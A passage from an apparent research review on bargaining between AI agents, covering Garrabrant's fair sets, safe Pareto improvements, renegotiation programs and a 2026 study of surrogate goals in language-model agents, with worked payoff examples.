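If players could adopt any fair sets, the sets might not overlap. Garrabrant therefore requires that, whatever the others do, each player has a response that keeps the outcome in its fair set. These responses must also vary in a suitably continuous way with the others' actions. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, then guarantees an overlap.

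In Garrabrant's second example, two players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma each choose a probability of cooperating. His numbers fit a game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit its own payoff falls below 1.1, it insists that the other's payoff fall 0.1 below 0.8.

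Let u be the first player's utility and v the second's. The first player's fair set requires v ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), and the second's requires u ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − v). At the best outcome that meets both conditions, u and v are equal, so u = 0.69 + 0.1u. Each player gets 23/30, or about 0.767, and cooperates about 77 per cent of the time. They lose nearly a quarter of what full cooperation would give them, but they avoid mutual defection.

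To see what incentives the penalty creates, suppose we change the second player's fair set so that it insists only that the first not get more than it does. Each player still gets 0.767, but both would have got 1 if the first had also been content with equality, so the first player loses by skewing its standard. The second player could have got 0.8 by giving in, so it loses about 0.03 by resisting. That small loss is worth accepting if it discourages other agents from skewing their standards, but an agent that cared only about this one game would give in. Norm-adaptive policies involve much the same trade-off between cooperating more often and conceding too much.

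The same method works in the 100-unit example. Suppose A would let B have 33.3 units, minus a tenth of any amount by which A's own share falls below 66.7. B would let A have 61.8, minus a tenth of any amount by which B's own share falls below 38.2. A then gets 61.3 units and B gets 32.8. The penalties waste about one unit more than Armstrong's variant, but B now loses roughly a tenth of a unit for each unit by which it lowers the share it considers fair for A.

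Garrabrant's procedure can still leave something to bargain over. In his third example, the first player considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates, and the second objects only to getting less than the first. Every outcome in which the first player cooperates is then Pareto-optimal and acceptable to both, and the second player could get anything from 1 to 2. Garrabrant lets the procedure choose arbitrarily among these outcomes, but separate agents would have to make the same arbitrary choice. He also has in mind agents with something like a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can predict the behaviour of agents who use the same device. Real agents' predictions would be much less reliable.

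### Making disagreement less costly

Agents will accept a compromise only if they expect to do better with it than without it, and they may disagree about what would happen without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken as its main example. If one player dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each gets −9. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each player 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 without the coin toss and will refuse it.

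A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Agents therefore don't need to predict which equilibrium they would have reached, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes equilibrium selection as "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem".

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with an example of two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise one. If both also demand the desert, the countries will fight a devastating war, and neither can predict whether this will happen.

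The countries could instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. They reach any settlement they would have reached before, but without armies, and what would have been a war is now a harmless diplomatic dispute. Both countries benefit, even though the commissions are no more likely to agree.

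This argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Those assumptions are modest compared with a theory of which division is rational. But each country's instruction must also be public, binding and conditional on the other's. Otherwise, one country could gain by raising an army after the other had agreed not to.

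Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a different way to achieve this, called a token game. The players commit in advance to how they will act on each result, then choose between tokens that have no meaning in themselves. In the paper's version of Chicken, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never normally choose this. But if the players commit to player 2 conceding after some token outcomes and to sharing the proceeds, they can move every payoff halfway towards 5. A player who would have got 5 still gets 5, one who would have got 1 gets 3, and a clash gives each player −2 instead of −9.

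Token games help A and B less. In this kind of SPI, each agent's new payoffs must be a straight-line rescaling of its old ones, and neither agent may be worse off in any outcome. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions are both on the Pareto frontier, so A's payoffs of 66.7 and 61.8 cannot change. A straight-line rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so breakdown would still give A nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a general version of this result for two players who can destroy some of their own utility but cannot transfer it. They also find that bets with an outside party make SPIs possible in almost any game that is not constant-sum, but A and B have no way to arrange such a bet together.

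An agent also needs a reason to choose an SPI over other ways of changing how it bargains. In the armies example, both countries do better under the SPI than under their original instructions, but one of them might do better still with a third option, such as bargaining more aggressively. DiGiovanni notes that Oesterheld himself has pointed out this gap in the justification for SPIs.

### Programs that renegotiate

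In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when agents with definite beliefs about each other would choose an SPI for their own benefit. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before acting.

Their main example has two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot gives the people they represent utilities of 3 and 1, the second gives 1 and 3, and the third gives 1 and 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person might expect the other's assistant to demand its favourite slot but give way to an assistant that never yields. The best response is then to use an assistant that never yields. If both people reason this way, their assistants demand different slots and the meeting does not take place.

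A renegotiation program avoids this by using an ordinary program as its default. If both players submit renegotiation programs, each program calculates what the two defaults would do together. If the result is inefficient and both programs specify the same improvement, such as the third slot here, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player never loses by letting its program renegotiate, provided it is certain that the other player will not punish it for doing so.

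But the programs might name different improvements. Each person's favourite slot is better for both than no meeting, so each program could again accept only the slot its own person prefers. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it could bring back the bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. A common rule then selects an efficient outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under certain conditions, players have no reason to reject sets that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, this guarantees each player a payoff of at least 1.

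The proof uses much the same idea as Yudkowsky's rule. The first player can offer fallback outcomes that give the second player no more than 1, which the second could have got by accepting the first player's favourite slot. If the fallback gave the second player more than that, they would have a reason to hold out for it.

The conditions are demanding. The players must know each other's payoffs and submit their programs independently. Each must also be certain that the extra fallback outcomes will not lead the other to reject outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. The other player plausibly won't do so if the extra outcomes do not reward stubbornness, but certainty is a lot to require of agents who know little about each other.

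The players cannot rely on getting more than the guarantee, even if they renegotiate many times and must make some improvement in every round. If each expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both will offer as little as possible until then and finish barely above the guaranteed payoffs. The players therefore still have to bargain over everything above the guarantee.

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda treats several of these conditions as open problems. One concern is that agents will demand more if they expect an SPI to soften the consequences of a clash, much as insured people may take more risks, and that others will then refuse to take part. One possible requirement is that an agent make the same demand whether or not the other takes part. A stricter one is that it make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. An agent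 that always demands 60 per cent, but would have demanded 50 if it had known that no SPI was available, meets only the weaker requirement.

The agenda also reports a flaw in the 2024 algorithm. The algorithm offers the fallback to any program of the right type, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks that making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not yet confirmed it formally. He expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, and mainly worries that hasty commitments by earlier systems or by people will rule out SPIs.

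### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) that an agent can set up largely by itself. Suppose Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can make his AI agent care exactly as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

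*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can behave this way. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each in two versions, one with an ordinary threat and one with an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, the company threatens to burn its own money. For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and measured how often the model gave in.

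Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal did not work well. Two other methods made its responses to the two kinds of threat much more similar. One was fine-tuning on examples. The other used three separate prompts, in which the model detected a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because the model might be less likely to give in if the prompt showed that the threat was harmless.

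The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and simple instructions without step-by-step reasoning changed them by more than 10.

These results show that designers can give a model fairly precise responses to a surrogate threat, at least when its only options are to give in or refuse. They provide less evidence about whether surrogate goals would make bargaining safer. The experiments had no threatening agent that could choose between the two threats, so they could not test whether such an agent would trust the surrogate goal and switch to burning money. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old. Even the stronger ones often gave in to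 pointless threats until the researchers told them not to.

### What agents without contact could use

Surrogate goals do not help agents who have no contact, because a threat works only if its target learns of it. The other methods need different amounts of information. The table shows what A and B would get under these methods if A favours the Nash solution and B favours Kalai–Smorodinsky.

| Method | What the agents need | A's units | B's units |
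| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong's variant | Each other's standard | 61.8 | 33.3 |
| Fair sets with a one-tenth penalty | Each other's standard and penalty | 61.3 | 32.8 |
| B sometimes rejects A's division | B must know A's demand | 61.8 on average | 30.9 on average |
| Renegotiation programs | Each other's code and a common protocol | At least 0 | At least 0 |

In the demand game, Armstrong's variant amounts to each agent demanding the share that the other's standard gives it. If both know the other's standard, A demands 61.8 and B demands 33.3. If only B wrongly assumes that the other shares its standard, B demands 38.2. The demands then total exactly 100 units, and B gets everything it considers fair because it didn't know A's standard. If only A makes this mistake, A gets its full 66.7. If both make it, their demands exceed 100 and they get nothing. Each agent would therefore prefer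 that only the other learn its counterpart's standard, which is the game of Chicken again.

The variant suits ECL better because each agent in ECL decides only what it gives to the other's goals. Alice can give Bob what she thinks he is due without knowing his standard. The objection about pirates is also weaker in ECL, because agents who take their own choices as evidence of others' choices should expect to receive less if they give less.

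Acausal traders who simulate each other might learn as much as they would from reading source code, but renegotiation also requires their programs to recognise each other and use the same rule for selecting an outcome from the overlap between their sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no conflict of interest over this rule, since they can adjust their sets to get the same outcomes under any rule. In their argument, one player names a rule and the others accept it in turn, but silent agents would have to guess the same rule. That should be easier than guessing the same division, because neither agent prefers one rule to another, but if their guesses differed, they would return to their defaults.

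Even with a common protocol, the guarantee would not help A and B. One efficient division gives A all 100 units and another gives B all of them, so the lowest efficient payoff for each is 0, the same as in breakdown. If they could first limit the divisions to those between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the guarantee would rise to 61.8 units for A and 33.3 for B, but they would have to agree on that range without communicating. The guarantee would help the two AI systems whose conflict would leave each at −60 much more, because it would raise both to 0.
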